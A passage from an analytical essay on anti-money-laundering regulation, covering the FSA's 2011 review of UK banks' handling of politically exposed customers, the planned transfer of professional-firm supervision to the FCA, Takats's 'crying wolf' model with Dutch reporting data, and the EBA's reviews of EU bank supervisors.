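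Legislation can have the same effect. The International Compliance Association's *How regulation broke the risk assessment*, written with the software firm Complyse, argues that firms built every assessment around the risk factors in the Money Laundering Regulations, such as customer, country and product. Boards then debate whether a country is "medium-high" without asking how a criminal would get past their controls. Complyse sells a platform meant to fix this problem, so the paper is partly an advertisement. But its distinction between scoring a circumstance and examining how a crime could happen is useful. A bank can update a country's score every year without deciding what it would do differently if the score rose.

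### The 2011 review of high-risk customers

The FSA tested the new regime most thoroughly four years after the reform. Between May 2010 and early 2011, its staff made 35 visits to 27 banking groups, eight of them major banks and the rest medium-sized or small. The FSA chose banks with high-risk products or customers, but selected none on suspicion of weak controls. The sample therefore represents banks with high-risk business rather than the whole industry.

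The inspectors mainly read customer files. They also read policies, risk assessments and committee minutes, and interviewed reporting officers and the relationship managers who look after wealthy clients. They concentrated on politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions, their families and their close associates), who may be able to profit from corruption. The FSA's *Banks' management of high money-laundering risk situations* (2011) concluded that around three-quarters of the banks, including most of the major ones, did not always manage these customers effectively.

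| What the bank should have done | Banks that fell short |
|---|---|
| Establish where the customer's wealth and funds came from | Three-quarters |
| Apply meaningful enhanced due diligence | More than half |
| Review customer information regularly and update it | More than half |
| Find out what the account was for | More than 40% |
| Understand who owned and controlled the customer | A third |

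Bank staff had recorded the source of customers' money in the files as "from business", "not known" or "money left over from shopping trips to the UK". A quarter of the banks stopped asking at the first obstacle, for instance when a customer said that his English was too poor to explain his wealth, or when staff thought it culturally unacceptable to ask. When a compliance officer in London asked one relationship manager about allegations of corruption against a customer, he replied that he did not know where the funds came from but that they were "definitely hers", and the London office asked nothing more. Other managers dismissed allegations because the customer was "very nice" or came "from a respectable family".

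Some banks researched customers and then ignored what they found. One commissioned an intelligence report that contained substantial allegations against a prospective customer, but accepted him because no court had convicted him. At another, a member of the AML team was happy to recommend a very high-risk customer "provided there is sufficient business to justify the risk". A large bank told the FSA that it could find nothing adverse about a wealthy customer from an oil-rich country, although the first result of an internet search for his name linked him to credible allegations of corruption.

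### Too much discretion or too little enforcement?

Banks abused their discretion. Some gave risky countries low scores, at times openly, to avoid carrying out enhanced checks on much of their business. One rated several such countries as low risk because it had "lots of dealings" with them. A small bank used a scoring system under which almost no customer could be rated high risk. At the private wealth arm of a major bank, staff had ticked "low" on almost every form for politically exposed customers, even when the file contained serious allegations. These banks treated risk assessment as a formality and used the result to justify doing less. A fixed list would have prevented this particular abuse because the banks' duties would not have depended on their own scores.

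However, many of the failures had nothing to do with discretion. The law required banks to carry out enhanced checks on the politically exposed customers it covered, whatever risk rating the bank gave them, and to establish where those customers' wealth came from. At one private bank the inspectors examined more than a hundred high-risk files and found that about a quarter had seriously deficient proof of identity or none at all, which the risk-based approach does not permit on any reading. The 2006 reform also cannot have caused several of the weaknesses, because the FSA had found the same ones in March 2001, when it investigated how British banks had handled accounts linked to Sani Abacha, Nigeria's former military ruler.

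By its own account, the FSA had not previously carried out significant work across the industry on politically exposed customers. When it did begin inspecting, one bank moved many of its customers from low to high risk a month before the inspectors arrived, and three added relevant information to their files for the first time shortly before a visit. The prospect of inspection led these banks to make changes within a few weeks that they had not made in years under the legal duty, although a hastily completed file may not mean better control of the customer.

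The same visits allow a rough comparison between rules and judgement. Inspectors checked whether banks included the required payer details in wire transfers, a duty with little room for interpretation, and found no major weaknesses. Most banks also took the necessary steps to identify customers and verify their identity. They did much worse at judging whether a rich customer's explanation of his wealth was plausible. This suggests that banks obey precise duties more reliably, which favours rules. But a transfer with complete and correct payer details can still move stolen money, and a fixed rule about sources of wealth might simply have led banks to add a document to files that gave the source as "from business", without judging whether that was plausible.

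The evidence suggests that weak enforcement was the main problem. Discretion made matters worse because it let banks avoid work while appearing respectable, and made the avoidance harder for inspectors to spot. Commercial interest also contributed. Many relationship managers were rewarded for profit and new business, and one bank charged their departments for each intelligence report, so they often chose not to order one.

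The FSA then fined Coutts, a private bank, £8.75 million in March 2012 for failings it had identified on a visit in October 2010, according to RPC's *FSA delivers on AML promise* (2012). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, fined Guaranty Trust Bank (UK) £525,000 that August. Comsure's *FCA fines bank for anti-money laundering failings* describes this as the fifth case to arise from the review and a classic example of a bank failing to follow its own policies, or to document that it had. Under a risk-based approach, a bank writes many of its own rules, and a supervisor can then enforce them.

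The review also left banks unsure what would have been enough. Clifford Chance's *FSA review of management of AML risk by Banks* (2011) noted that the FSA demanded "meaningful information" about wealth without explaining what that might include. The FSA did publish long lists of good and poor practice, and told firms it would expect them to take these into account once it had consulted on them. The lists remain in the regulator's handbook, in the FCA's *FCTR 12 Banks’ management of high money-laundering risk situations (2011)*, which gives treating annual reviews as a tick-box exercise as one example of poor practice. Five years after withdrawing its sourcebook, the regulator was again supplying detail, this time as examples that a bank might copy without knowing how much each one mattered.

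The review could not have found much defensive compliance, because the inspectors sampled the files of high-risk customers. One finding hints that uniform checks are not always defensive. Most large banks compared all their customers every day with databases of politically exposed persons, which the law did not require. Automated checks can cost so little that screening everybody is cheaper than working out whom to screen, and many large firms said that it was more efficient.

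### Twenty-five supervisors

In 2008 some small firms told the FSA that they rated their business as low risk because lawyers and accountants had introduced it. That reasoning is sound only if someone makes sure that lawyers and accountants check their clients, and that job belonged to many supervisors other than the FSA.

Suppose an offshore company buys a flat in Manchester with a mortgage. The FCA supervises the bank, HM Revenue and Customs supervises the estate agent, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority supervises the solicitor. The accountant who set up the company may answer to any of several professional bodies. All of them apply the same Money Laundering Regulations, but each decides how often to inspect, what standard files should meet and how severely to punish failings. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright counts 22 professional bodies and three public supervisors: the FCA, HM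 Revenue and Customs and the Gambling Commission.

The Treasury reviewed this arrangement in 2017 and kept it, but put the professional bodies under a new Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) to make their work more consistent. OPBAS opened inside the FCA in 2018. It assesses the bodies, and they inspect individual firms. In its 2019 and 2021 reports, OPBAS found that most of the bodies had not yet fully put a risk-based approach into practice. Supervisors of lawyers and accountants in other countries have done no better in FATF's evaluations, so the number of British supervisors cannot fully explain this finding.

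A professional body also has a conflict of interest that a public supervisor lacks, because it may represent the people it inspects and usually depends on their fees. A second layer of supervision can expose this conflict but does not remove it. In October 2025 the government decided to abandon the arrangement and have the FCA supervise legal, accountancy, and trust and company service firms itself. Its aim was to tackle "continued weakness in supervision", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *FCA to Become UK’s Sole AML/CTF Supervisor for Professional Services Firms*. The change affects about 6,500 solicitors' firms, according to Legal Futures' *FCA to take over anti-money laundering supervision of all lawyers*.

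### Where the transfer stands

The transfer was not yet law in late 2026. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May, and Tax Adviser's *Amendments probe AML supervision changes* (2026) identifies clause 14 as the legal basis for the transfer. The Bill reached the House of Commons on 15 September and had reached committee stage there when UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) was last updated on 27 November. Once the Bill passes, ministers will still need secondary legislation to move the responsibilities, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Financial Services and Markets Bill second reading briefing* (2026).

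The FCA will then take on firms in phases. The government expects the first to move before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030 (Rose, *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*, 2026). The FCA will also register professional firms and publish the register, so that anyone can see which of them may legally do the work (UK government, *Powers Consultation Response*). OPBAS will continue during the transition and should then close (A&O Shearman, *HMT consultation response on reform of UK's AML/CTF supervisory regime*, 2026). The plan excludes estate agents, so the sale of the Manchester flat would still involve two supervisors, down from four.

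The reform changes who inspects firms but leaves their duties largely unchanged. The Treasury has adjusted those duties separately, through the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2023. Since January 2024, banks have had to assume at the outset that British politicians and officials pose less risk than foreign ones, and must apply less extensive checks to them unless there are other signs of higher risk. The rule is unusual because it requires banks to do less. A bank can no longer cite caution alone as a reason to demand as much paperwork from a backbench MP as from a minister in a foreign government.

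### Do sector supervisors know their firms better?

The professional bodies reply that they understand their members' work. In Scottish Legal News' *Law Society*, David Gordon of the Law Society of Scotland cites the society's "unique sector expertise" and nearly two decades of supervision, and calls the transfer "a profound mistake". The society also warns that if the FCA barred a law firm from handling property sales while the firm still held a buyer's money, the buyer might wait a long time to get it back. At present the society can step in and complete the purchase, but it believes that neither it nor the FCA could do so under the proposals.

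This is a strong objection, but Parliament could meet it by giving one of them the power. The argument from expertise is harder to address through legislation. Under the risk-based approach, an inspector has to judge whether it was odd for a client to buy through a trust, and she will judge better if she has seen many such purchases. But relying on judgement also makes 22 separate bodies likely to disagree. Risk-based supervision therefore strengthens the case for both specialists and a single supervisor, and the FCA would need to recruit or train people who know the professions.

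Peers doubted it had a plan for this. In the debate Rose reports, Baroness Kramer said the FCA seemed to want the professional bodies to go on providing guidance and education without pay. She thought OPBAS was already dealing with fragmentation "reasonably effectively". Lord Vaux objected that firms would now answer to two regulators, one for money laundering and one for everything else, and called the government's assessment of the cost "almost laughably poor". The minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, knew of no calculation of that cost but did not expect it to be materially greater.

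The banks' history also gives some reason for caution about the benefits of a single supervisor. Banks had one from the Abacha investigation to the 2011 review, and it found many of the same faults in both. Standards in some areas varied widely from bank to bank. A single supervisor can apply one policy to everyone, which 22 bodies will struggle to do, but firms will notice the difference only if it also inspects them often enough and punishes the failings it finds.

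Until the transfer is complete, the bodies must keep supervising firms they are about to lose. The Labour peer Margaret Hodge supports the change but worries about this interval. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, she suggests giving OPBAS the power to censure offenders publicly and levy fines in the meantime.

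## The Netherlands and the fear of being blamed

British banks misused their discretion at a time when inspectors rarely looked at the banks' riskiest customers. Dutch banks had similar discretion and, for years, even less to fear. From 2018, prosecutors and the central bank punished them heavily, but their duties remained risk-based. The Netherlands is therefore a good place to study how fear of blame affects banks that have to use their judgement.

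### A model of crying wolf

The usual starting point is Előd Takáts's economic theory of suspicious transaction reports, *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). It considers a single payment that is either honest or money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the payment, which gives it a high or low signal that is right more often than not but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time.

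The government sees only whether a report has arrived. The bank cannot fit everything it knows about a customer into a short form, and nobody can reconstruct later what its staff knew when they decided whether to report. The government chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 payments in 10,000 are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will be high for 90 of the criminal payments and 990 of the honest ones. If the bank reports only the payments with a high signal, the government receives 1,080 reports, and one in 12 concerns laundering. Among the 8,920 payments the bank does not report, the proportion is one in 892, so investigators know where to look. If the bank reports all 10,000 payments, one report in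 100 concerns laundering, and investigators learn nothing they didn't already know.

Why would a bank report a payment that it thinks is honest? Let *b* be the chance that a payment with a low signal is laundering after all, *i* the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. Reporting the payment anyway pays when

*b* × *i* × *F* > *c*.

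In the example *b* is 1/892. If *i* is 1% and a report costs $50, the bank will report every payment once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million. If monitoring costs $1 a payment, the bank would rather risk a fine below about $71,000 than pay for monitoring. Between those two figures, it monitors every payment and reports only the suspicious ones, which is what the government wants.

Takáts calls the result an "information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. As the fine increases, prosecutions rise and then fall back to the level expected if banks reported nothing. At that point society is worse off than with no reports, because the banks have still paid for monitoring and paperwork.

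The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Governments investigate serious crime harder, so unreported laundering is more likely to be discovered, and the bank's expected penalty rises even if the fine stays the same. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States increased both investigations and fines. The number of reports filed by American banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and did not recover. In 2005 the American financial intelligence unit complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

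These trends fit the model but do not prove it. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks, and Takáts had no direct measure of the reports' quality. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses such a measure for Italy. It compares banks' reports before and after inspections and finds that inspections led to more reports, notably when the authority took action afterwards. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This does not refute Takáts, because Italian banks may have been on the rising part of the curve, where more pressure still helps. A supervisor therefore needs to know how frightened its banks already are before it decides whether to increase the pressure.

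Takáts suggests three remedies. The government could lower the fines, or promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for a set period, a kind of safe harbour. It could also charge a fee for each report, because every needless report makes the others less useful and the bank that files it does not bear that loss. The fees could go back to the industry as a whole, so that the industry would lose no money but each bank would still have a reason to file fewer needless reports.

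### The Dutch exception

In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, published three years later, Unger and van Waarden (2009) of Utrecht University compared the United States with the Netherlands, where banks had apparently not over-reported. Both countries had begun with fixed criteria for what to report, and both then asked banks to report what they themselves found suspicious. The United States made this change in 1996, while keeping its old rule on cash transactions above $10,000, and the Netherlands followed in 2005. Governments hoped for fewer and better reports. Drawing on earlier research, Unger and van Waarden say that most countries got more reports and worse ones, though their own figures cover only these two countries.

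American deposit-taking institutions filed 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer firms, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Per million inhabitants, they fell from 3,102 to 1,532, below the American figure of 2,152. The Dutch reports seemed useful, since the financial intelligence unit judged 48% of those from banks suspicious enough to pass on to investigators. Dutch convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. Unger and van Waarden put the Dutch rate at 15 convictions a year per million inhabitants, against about three in American federal courts. Their total of 1,200 convictions between 2002 and 2007 works out nearer 12 if it covers six full years, still well above the American rate.

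They attribute the difference to legal culture. In the United States, heavy penalties, frequent lawsuits and unpredictable courts lead firms to protect themselves, a style that the political scientist Robert Kagan calls "adversarial legalism". The United States had 373 lawyers per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 84 in the Netherlands. Dutch inspectors preferred to advise and educate, and officials wrote the 2005 reporting criteria together with the banking association and other trade bodies.

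### Rival causes

Several more ordinary explanations could account for some of the same figures. The 2005 criteria also raised one of the thresholds above which banks had to report automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000. That would have cut the number of reports however nervous the banks were. Afterwards, 94% of banks' reports were based on their own suspicion, so automatic reports had almost disappeared. Some of the fall therefore came from the threshold change, but Unger and van Waarden do not say how much.

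The fall also depends on leaving out the money transfer firms, which was reasonable because two large ones had recently come under the reporting duty and filed huge numbers of small transactions. With them included, Dutch reports rose in 2007, from 172,873 to 214,040. In the published comparison with the United States, the American figure covers only deposit-taking institutions, while the Dutch one also includes casinos, car dealers and notaries. Dutch banks alone filed only 5,900 reports in 2007, or about 360 per million inhabitants, so the contrast between the two countries' banks was greater than the comparison shows.

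The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on numbers. The 48% figure covers only one year, so it cannot show an improvement. It also reflects the work of the financial intelligence unit, which could check a report against police, tax and social security files. The Netherlands made laundering a separate offence only in 2001, and criminal cases take years, so convictions would probably have risen anyway.

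The effect of culture is hardest to separate from the effect of the size of the fines. American banks had paid between $24 million and $80 million each for failing to report. The Dutch maximum was €150,000, and hardly anyone paid it. Prosecutors received about 370 cases in six years and settled three-quarters of them with fines of between €175 and €11,250. In Takáts's model, such small fines would be enough on their own to explain why Dutch banks did not over-report. Unger and van Waarden accept that fines matter but argue that a country cannot adjust them freely, because they are part of its wider legal system.

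Nobody could settle this in 2009. It would have taken a Dutch government willing to punish banks on an American scale.

### After the settlements

In September 2018 the bank ING agreed to pay €775 million to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors accused it of letting money laundering go unimpeded for several years, as DutchNews' *More Dutch banks are not taking money laundering seriously* (2018) reported. ABN AMRO, another large bank, settled for hundreds of millions in 2021. The central bank found failings across the sector, and by 2022 it had 28 banks in remediation programmes, which required them to repair their controls by agreed dates.

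The effect on reporting was enormous. The figures below combine Unger and van Waarden's data for 2007 with later ones from the central bank.

| Year | Reports from banks | Reports from banks declared suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,900 | 2,848 | 48% |
| 2017 | 22,789 | 4,163 | 18% |
| 2018 | 67,524 | 15,437 | 23% |
| 2019 | 147,952 | 12,919 | 9% |
| 2020 | 245,143 | 40,382 | 16% |
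| 2021 | 262,991 | 47,325 | 18% |

Dutch courts had not come to work like American ones in the meantime, but the penalties had changed, and the banks' behaviour changed with them. This favours Takáts's explanation over the cultural one. A defender of the cultural explanation could answer that enforcement had become more adversarial. But that would mean this part of the culture had changed within a few years, whereas Unger and van Waarden had described legal systems as the product of decades or centuries.

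The later history also casts doubt on the good reputation of the earlier reports. Some Dutch banks may have reported little in 2007 because they were not looking very hard.

The large fall in the share of reports declared suspicious, however, came before 2018, so the table does not show banks crying wolf as soon as the settlements began. Between 2017 and 2021 the number of reports rose more than elevenfold and the share ended where it had started, so by this measure the extra reports were about as useful as the old ones. Convictions for money laundering also rose, from roughly 600 in 2016 to 1,100 in 2020. This looks like the rising part of Takáts's curve, as in Italy. The share is a rough measure, since the unit declares some reports suspicious only because a name matches a police list, and it varies a good deal from year to year.

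There is more reason to worry about the years after 2021. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026), the national audit office, counted more than 530,000 reports from banks in 2024. Of the reports from all sources, the financial intelligence unit declared 14% suspicious in 2020 and only 3% in 2024. But much of the growth in reports came from payment firms and other businesses, and the unit could not keep up. In 2024 the eight banks in the audit had about 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering, and the unit had 64. The unit keeps no record of which reports it has examined, so the 3% may reflect its capacity more than the banks' reporting.

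The auditors therefore read a sample of 1,015 reports themselves, as described in their full report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("Large consequences, unknown returns", 2026). They scored the 647 reports that did not concern fraud from 1 to 6, on questions such as whether the bank had made clear who was involved and why it had reported the payment. Among five larger banks, three averaged 4.8 or 4.9, one 3.8 and one 2.7. All five worked under the same law and supervisor, so fear cannot be the whole reason for bad reports.

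One finding does come close to the behaviour in the model. Banks sometimes filed a large batch of reports within a few days, often on a single day. At one large bank, quality dropped considerably during such a peak, mainly because staff pasted in standard sentences with no explanation. The auditors saw signs that the peaks followed deadlines agreed with the central bank, such as finishing a task by the end of a quarter. A bank that files reports to meet such a deadline is reporting to satisfy its supervisor, and investigators learn little from the batch.

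### The arithmetic of defensive checks

The same reasoning applies to customer due diligence, where a bank weighs the savings from a lighter check against the expected cost of blame. The purely illustrative figures below show what a safe harbour would change.

A full check costs a bank $150 more than a simplified one. If the bank uses the simplified check, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a supervisor will reject the low-risk rating, and a rejection costs $500,000 in remedial work, lawyers and penalties. The expected loss is $250 per customer, so the bank saves an average of $100 per customer by checking everyone fully, even if it is quite sure that its customers are honest.

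If the supervisor publishes a safe harbour that cuts the chance of a loss to 1 in 10,000 for a bank following its steps, the expected loss falls to $50 per customer and the simplified check becomes cheaper than the full one. For a bank with 100,000 such customers, full checks cost an extra $15 million. Simplified checks on the same customers carry an expected loss of $25 million without the safe harbour and $5 million with it.

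The bank changes its decision when the chance of rejection falls below 3 in 10,000. A supervisor could get the same result by leaving that chance at 1 in 2,000 and reducing the cost of rejection to less than $300,000. It could also start to punish needless checks, a risk that most banks can currently treat as zero. If an adverse finding for checking too much also cost $500,000, a chance of slightly more than 1 in 5,000 would be enough to change the bank's decision.

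The arithmetic leaves out a drawback of safe harbours. Some launderers will meet the conditions, and the bank will then have less reason to examine them closely. The supervisor has to decide how many such cases it can accept in return for sparing everyone else that scrutiny.

### The central bank changes course

The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, gave much the same diagnosis in *From recovery to balance* (2022). It wrote that banks took a "rule-based approach to satisfying the open standard" because they feared that the central bank would call them to account. As an example, it cited banks questioning politicians, and even politicians' children, when the risk did not warrant it.

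The central bank had surveyed the four largest banks. In 2021 they spent more than €1.1 billion on this work, 8% of their administrative costs, and employed over 10,000 full-time staff to do it. They ended their relationship with 7,700 customers because of money laundering or terrorist financing risks, about twice as many as in 2016. That was 0.02% of their private customers and 0.17% of their business customers. Another 45,000 or so kept their accounts with restrictions, for example on the use of cash.

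Many of the 7,700 had a low or moderate risk rating when the bank dropped them. The central bank thought this might mean the ratings were faulty. But the category includes customers who refused to answer the bank's questions, so a bank may instead have dropped some of them over an incomplete file, with no particular suspicion of crime.

Customers who went to court over a closed account won relatively often, since judges recognised that life without a bank account is difficult. Unger and van Waarden had predicted that courts would gradually turn vague standards back into rules. They expected this to take longer in the Netherlands because the Dutch litigate less, and they had not foreseen that so many of the cases would come from customers trying to keep their accounts. These judgments meant that banks could also be blamed for closing an account.

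The report distinguished between underestimating a risk, which leads to too few checks, and overestimating it, which leads to too many. Supervisors had concentrated on the first mistake. The central bank now accepted that supervisors also had a role in countering the second, and promised guidance on low-risk situations. It also proposed that banks report "suspicious" transactions, as most countries require, instead of the wider Dutch category of "unusual" ones.

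### What followed

The Dutch banking association, the NVB, has since drawn up industry baselines on how to apply the law according to risk. A baseline gives less protection than a safe harbour because an industry text cannot bind the supervisor, but it gives analysts who fear blame something to cite. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Proportionality in perspective* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of five banks, in which those that had adopted the baseline on politically exposed persons tended to rate fewer of them as high risk. This suggests that the baselines help, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small and the banks that adopted the baseline may already have been more willing to use judgement.

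The survey also found that bank analysts regarded a higher risk rating as the safest choice, because the colleagues who review their decisions look mainly for customers rated too low. In one example, an analyst raises a restaurant's rating after noticing cash going into its account, though restaurants commonly take cash and nothing else looks suspicious. Published lists of warning signs make this worse when banks treat any single sign as enough reason to raise a rating. However, the banks rated most small businesses and homeowners' associations as low risk.

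The central bank was slow to change its inspections. The Court of Audit read 31 of the central bank's examinations and assessments from 2020 to 2024, and only one mentioned needless checks. Most of the remediation programmes running in 2020 were still unfinished at the end of 2024, and at most banks they had overrun by three or four years. In these programmes the central bank concentrated on whether a bank had completed the agreed measures, which left little room for either side to weigh risks. It had only about 19 full-time staff to supervise banks' financial crime controls, and its plan for 2025 listed 11 examinations it could not carry out for lack of staff.

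The central bank told the auditors that its own strictness might have contributed to the excess. It also blamed the settlements and fines, the banks' outdated computer systems and uneven expertise, and a law so open-ended that banks filled the gaps with very detailed internal instructions. The auditors could not test these claims, but they noticed that banks may treat the central bank's examples of how to comply as obligations, but that they also do more than necessary to be safe when it leaves their questions unanswered. British banks reacted to the steering group's guidance in much the same way.

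Some of the heaviest checks fell on people who were not obviously the riskiest. Mosques told the auditors that banks asked about the purpose and source of their transactions even when no cash or foreign transfer was involved. The Catholic and Protestant churches the auditors interviewed did not report this. Most restaurant and hotel owners did not find the checks especially burdensome, although their sector has a high risk of money laundering. In the sample of reports to the financial intelligence unit, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far more than their share of the population. The auditors saw signs of discrimination but could not explain the figure, and noted that labour migrants, for instance, may more often be victims of exploitation. Former politicians and judges also complained, but the law itself requires extra checks on them, so the banks' caution is only part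 of the cause.

The ministries and the central bank had not evaluated whether the effort reduced money laundering, which is estimated at €15 billion to €20 billion a year. The eight banks' costs rose from €1.16 billion in 2021 to about €1.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 16.7% after inflation. Ordinary operations now account for most of the spending, so it will continue after the remediation programmes end.

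Banks still face penalties for checking customers too little. In July 2026 De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank, fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million over its checks on some high-risk customers, according to ABN AMRO's statement. The files dated from September 2023 to September 2024, and the central bank found that staff had often closed investigations although essential information was missing. The fine is consistent with the promise of 2022, since a risk-based supervisor should be strict about high-risk customers. It also shows that years of heavy spending had not made the bank's checks on these customers thorough. But a compliance officer at another bank would find no comparable fine for questioning a mosque excessively.

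Two further changes will affect the incentive to over-report, one strengthening it and the other weakening it. In October 2025 the large banks said they expected to cut about 2,600 jobs in financial crime control within two years as artificial intelligence took over routine tasks, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). Takáts had warned in 2006 that technology would make reports cheaper to file and so encourage banks to over-report. In 2027 new European rules will end the Dutch duty to report at a lower threshold than other countries, as the Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026) notes. Dutch lawmakers had chosen the word "unusual" so that banks would not have to investigate more deeply before each report. Once banks have to establish a suspicion first, every report will cost them more, which is roughly the effect Takáts intended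 his fee to have.

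## The European Union's return to detailed common rules

Dutch lawmakers could choose their own reporting threshold because the European Union had legislated by directive. A directive sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own law to achieve it, whereas a regulation applies directly in every member state, in the same words. The Union had governed customer due diligence by directive since 1991, but in 2024 it adopted a regulation that banks must follow from July 2027.

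### Risk-based duties, applied nationally

The EU's third AML directive, adopted in 2005, incorporated FATF's 2003 revision and let banks vary their checks according to risk, as long as they could show their supervisor that the extent of the checks was appropriate. The directive itself still specified some low-risk customers, including listed companies and domestic public authorities, and exempted banks from the ordinary checks on them.

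The fourth directive, of 2015, followed FATF's 2012 text and withdrew those automatic exemptions. A bank now had to establish that a particular relationship carried lower risk before it could use simplified due diligence. Member states and banks had to assess their risks in writing, and supervisors had to adjust their inspections to the risks they found.

Both directives set minimum duties, so national parliaments could demand more. National supervisors then decided what counted as satisfactory checks, and banks used their own judgement within those expectations. A bank with branches in six countries might therefore need six procedures for the same kind of customer, and a launderer could look for the country with the least strict supervisor.

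### The supervisory cycle

The 2015 directive required guidelines for supervisors to make their practices more consistent. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the Union agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, wrote the first version with two sister agencies in 2016. The current version is *The Risk-Based Supervision Guidelines* (EBA, 2021). National authorities must make every effort to follow it, and must tell the EBA if they do not. It describes a four-step cycle, illustrated here with a hypothetical country that has one big retail bank, forty village savings banks and a small private bank that serves foreign-owned companies.

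The supervisor first identifies what makes each bank risky. It uses national and European risk assessments and information from the police, the tax office, the financial intelligence unit and the prudential supervisors, who monitor banks' solvency. It may assess the forty savings banks together as a single cluster. If one of them starts taking customers from abroad, or if doubts arise about its owners' integrity, the supervisor should assess that bank separately.

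The supervisor then rates the risk. Inherent risk is the risk before the bank's controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. The supervisor gives each risk factor a weight, but the weights must not make it impossible for any bank to be rated high risk. A bank's size alone does not show how exposed it is. If the supervisor has no reliable evidence about a bank's controls, it should rate the bank on inherent risk. It may overrule a computer-generated score, provided that it records why. The guidelines offer four categories and combine them as follows.

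| Inherent risk | Residual risk if controls work | Residual risk if controls change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Less significant | Less significant | Less significant |
| Moderately significant | Less significant | Moderately significant |
| Significant | Less or moderately significant | Significant |
| Very significant | Moderately significant or significant | Very significant |

In two of the cells, the guidelines allow either of two categories. Two supervisors could both follow the guidelines and agree that the private bank's business is very risky and that its controls work, yet put it in different categories and inspect it at different intervals.

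In the third step, the supervisor uses the ratings to write a strategy for several years and a plan for the next one or two. It can vary how often it examines a bank, whether it does so on site or remotely, which controls it looks at, and how many customer files and payments it tests. The private bank should get frequent visits with plenty of testing, because reading a risky bank's policies is unlikely to be enough. The savings banks need less attention but still some, and the plan should leave room for unforeseen risks. Finally, the supervisor reviews how well its ratings and method worked, and starts again.

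### Forty supervisors under review

Every bank supervisor in the Union had told the EBA that it followed the 2016 guidelines or intended to. After a series of laundering scandals at European banks, the EBA decided in 2018 to check whether they did. By 2024 its staff, helped by experts from national authorities, had reviewed 40 authorities. According to the EBA's *Competent authorities have made significant progress*, these were all the authorities responsible for supervising banks' financial crime controls in thirty states of the Union and the wider European Economic Area.

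Each review covered three years of supervision. The reviewers sent every authority the same core questions, read its documents, and interviewed its staff, the financial intelligence unit and a sample of local banks. They did not score the authorities, and the published summaries do not link faults to particular countries. Outsiders therefore cannot rank the supervisors or test whether laundering was more common where supervision had worse faults.

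The EBA's *Report on Competent Authorities’ Approaches to the AML/CFT Supervision of Banks* (2020) covers the first seven authorities reviewed, in five states. Most of them made narrow checks, such as whether a bank held an up-to-date copy of a beneficial owner's passport. In some cases inspectors confirmed that a bank had written a risk assessment but did not feel competent to judge whether it made sense. One authority had assessed the risks of electronic money because the European Commission's Union-wide assessment recommended doing so, although its staff said that electronic money was not available in their country. It had not assessed risks that mattered more to its banks. In these cases supervisors were ticking boxes although the law required them to use judgement.

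Elaborate scoring did not help much. One authority asked banks for data on more than 400 risk factors a year and used only a quarter of them. Many authorities gave so much weight to size that a small bank could hardly be rated high risk, whoever its customers were. Most relied on banks' own opinions of their controls, which could leave serious problems undetected. The EBA's *Second Report on Competent Authorities’ Approaches to the AML/CFT Supervision of Banks* (2022), which covers seven more authorities, describes a bank rated as low risk that told the reviewers about serious breaches over several years. The bank had not reported them, and its supervisor had not found them. Some authorities inspected only the three or four largest banks in the country.

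Another authority treated a bank's refusals of customers as a sign of strong controls, without considering that some of them might be unwarranted. Under that method, a bank would have improved its score by refusing the pensioner without a passport.

The reviews also contain some of the best available evidence of inconsistent supervision. In some states two authorities supervised the same banks, which is close to the ideal test of giving two inspectors the same file. In one such case the authorities had reached different conclusions about the banks' risks, and neither had asked to see the other's method. The EBA's *Third Report on Competent Authorities’ Approaches to the AML/CFT Supervision of Banks* (2023), which covers twelve authorities in nine states, describes a supervisor whose risk assessment never defined "non-resident". Its staff interpreted the term in different ways, and so did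 the banks.

Banks in many of these countries told the reviewers that they were not always sure what their supervisor expected or which of its many communications were binding. More detail does not always solve this problem, as the reviewers also found guidance so prescriptive that it did not help banks manage risk. One authority inspected so often, with external audits in between, that banks had no time for fundamental changes. They made what the EBA calls "quick fixes" and waited for the next instruction.

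Penalties were often too weak to deter banks. In the first round, many authorities had fixed fines for particular breaches. These were usually very low, and banks said they treated them as a cost of doing business. These banks were at the opposite end of Takáts's curve from Dutch banks after 2018, although both operated under the same directive.

### Progress on paper

The EBA's *Final Report on Competent Authorities’ Approaches* (2025) describes what the authorities did after their reviews. Almost half had lacked a supervisory strategy when they were reviewed, and 71% of those have since written one. Of the authorities that already had a manual for inspectors, 81% reported revising it. About two-thirds had largely or fully dealt with the criticism of how they used their inspection tools. The EBA concludes that supervision has become more effective overall, despite shortages of staff and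 money.

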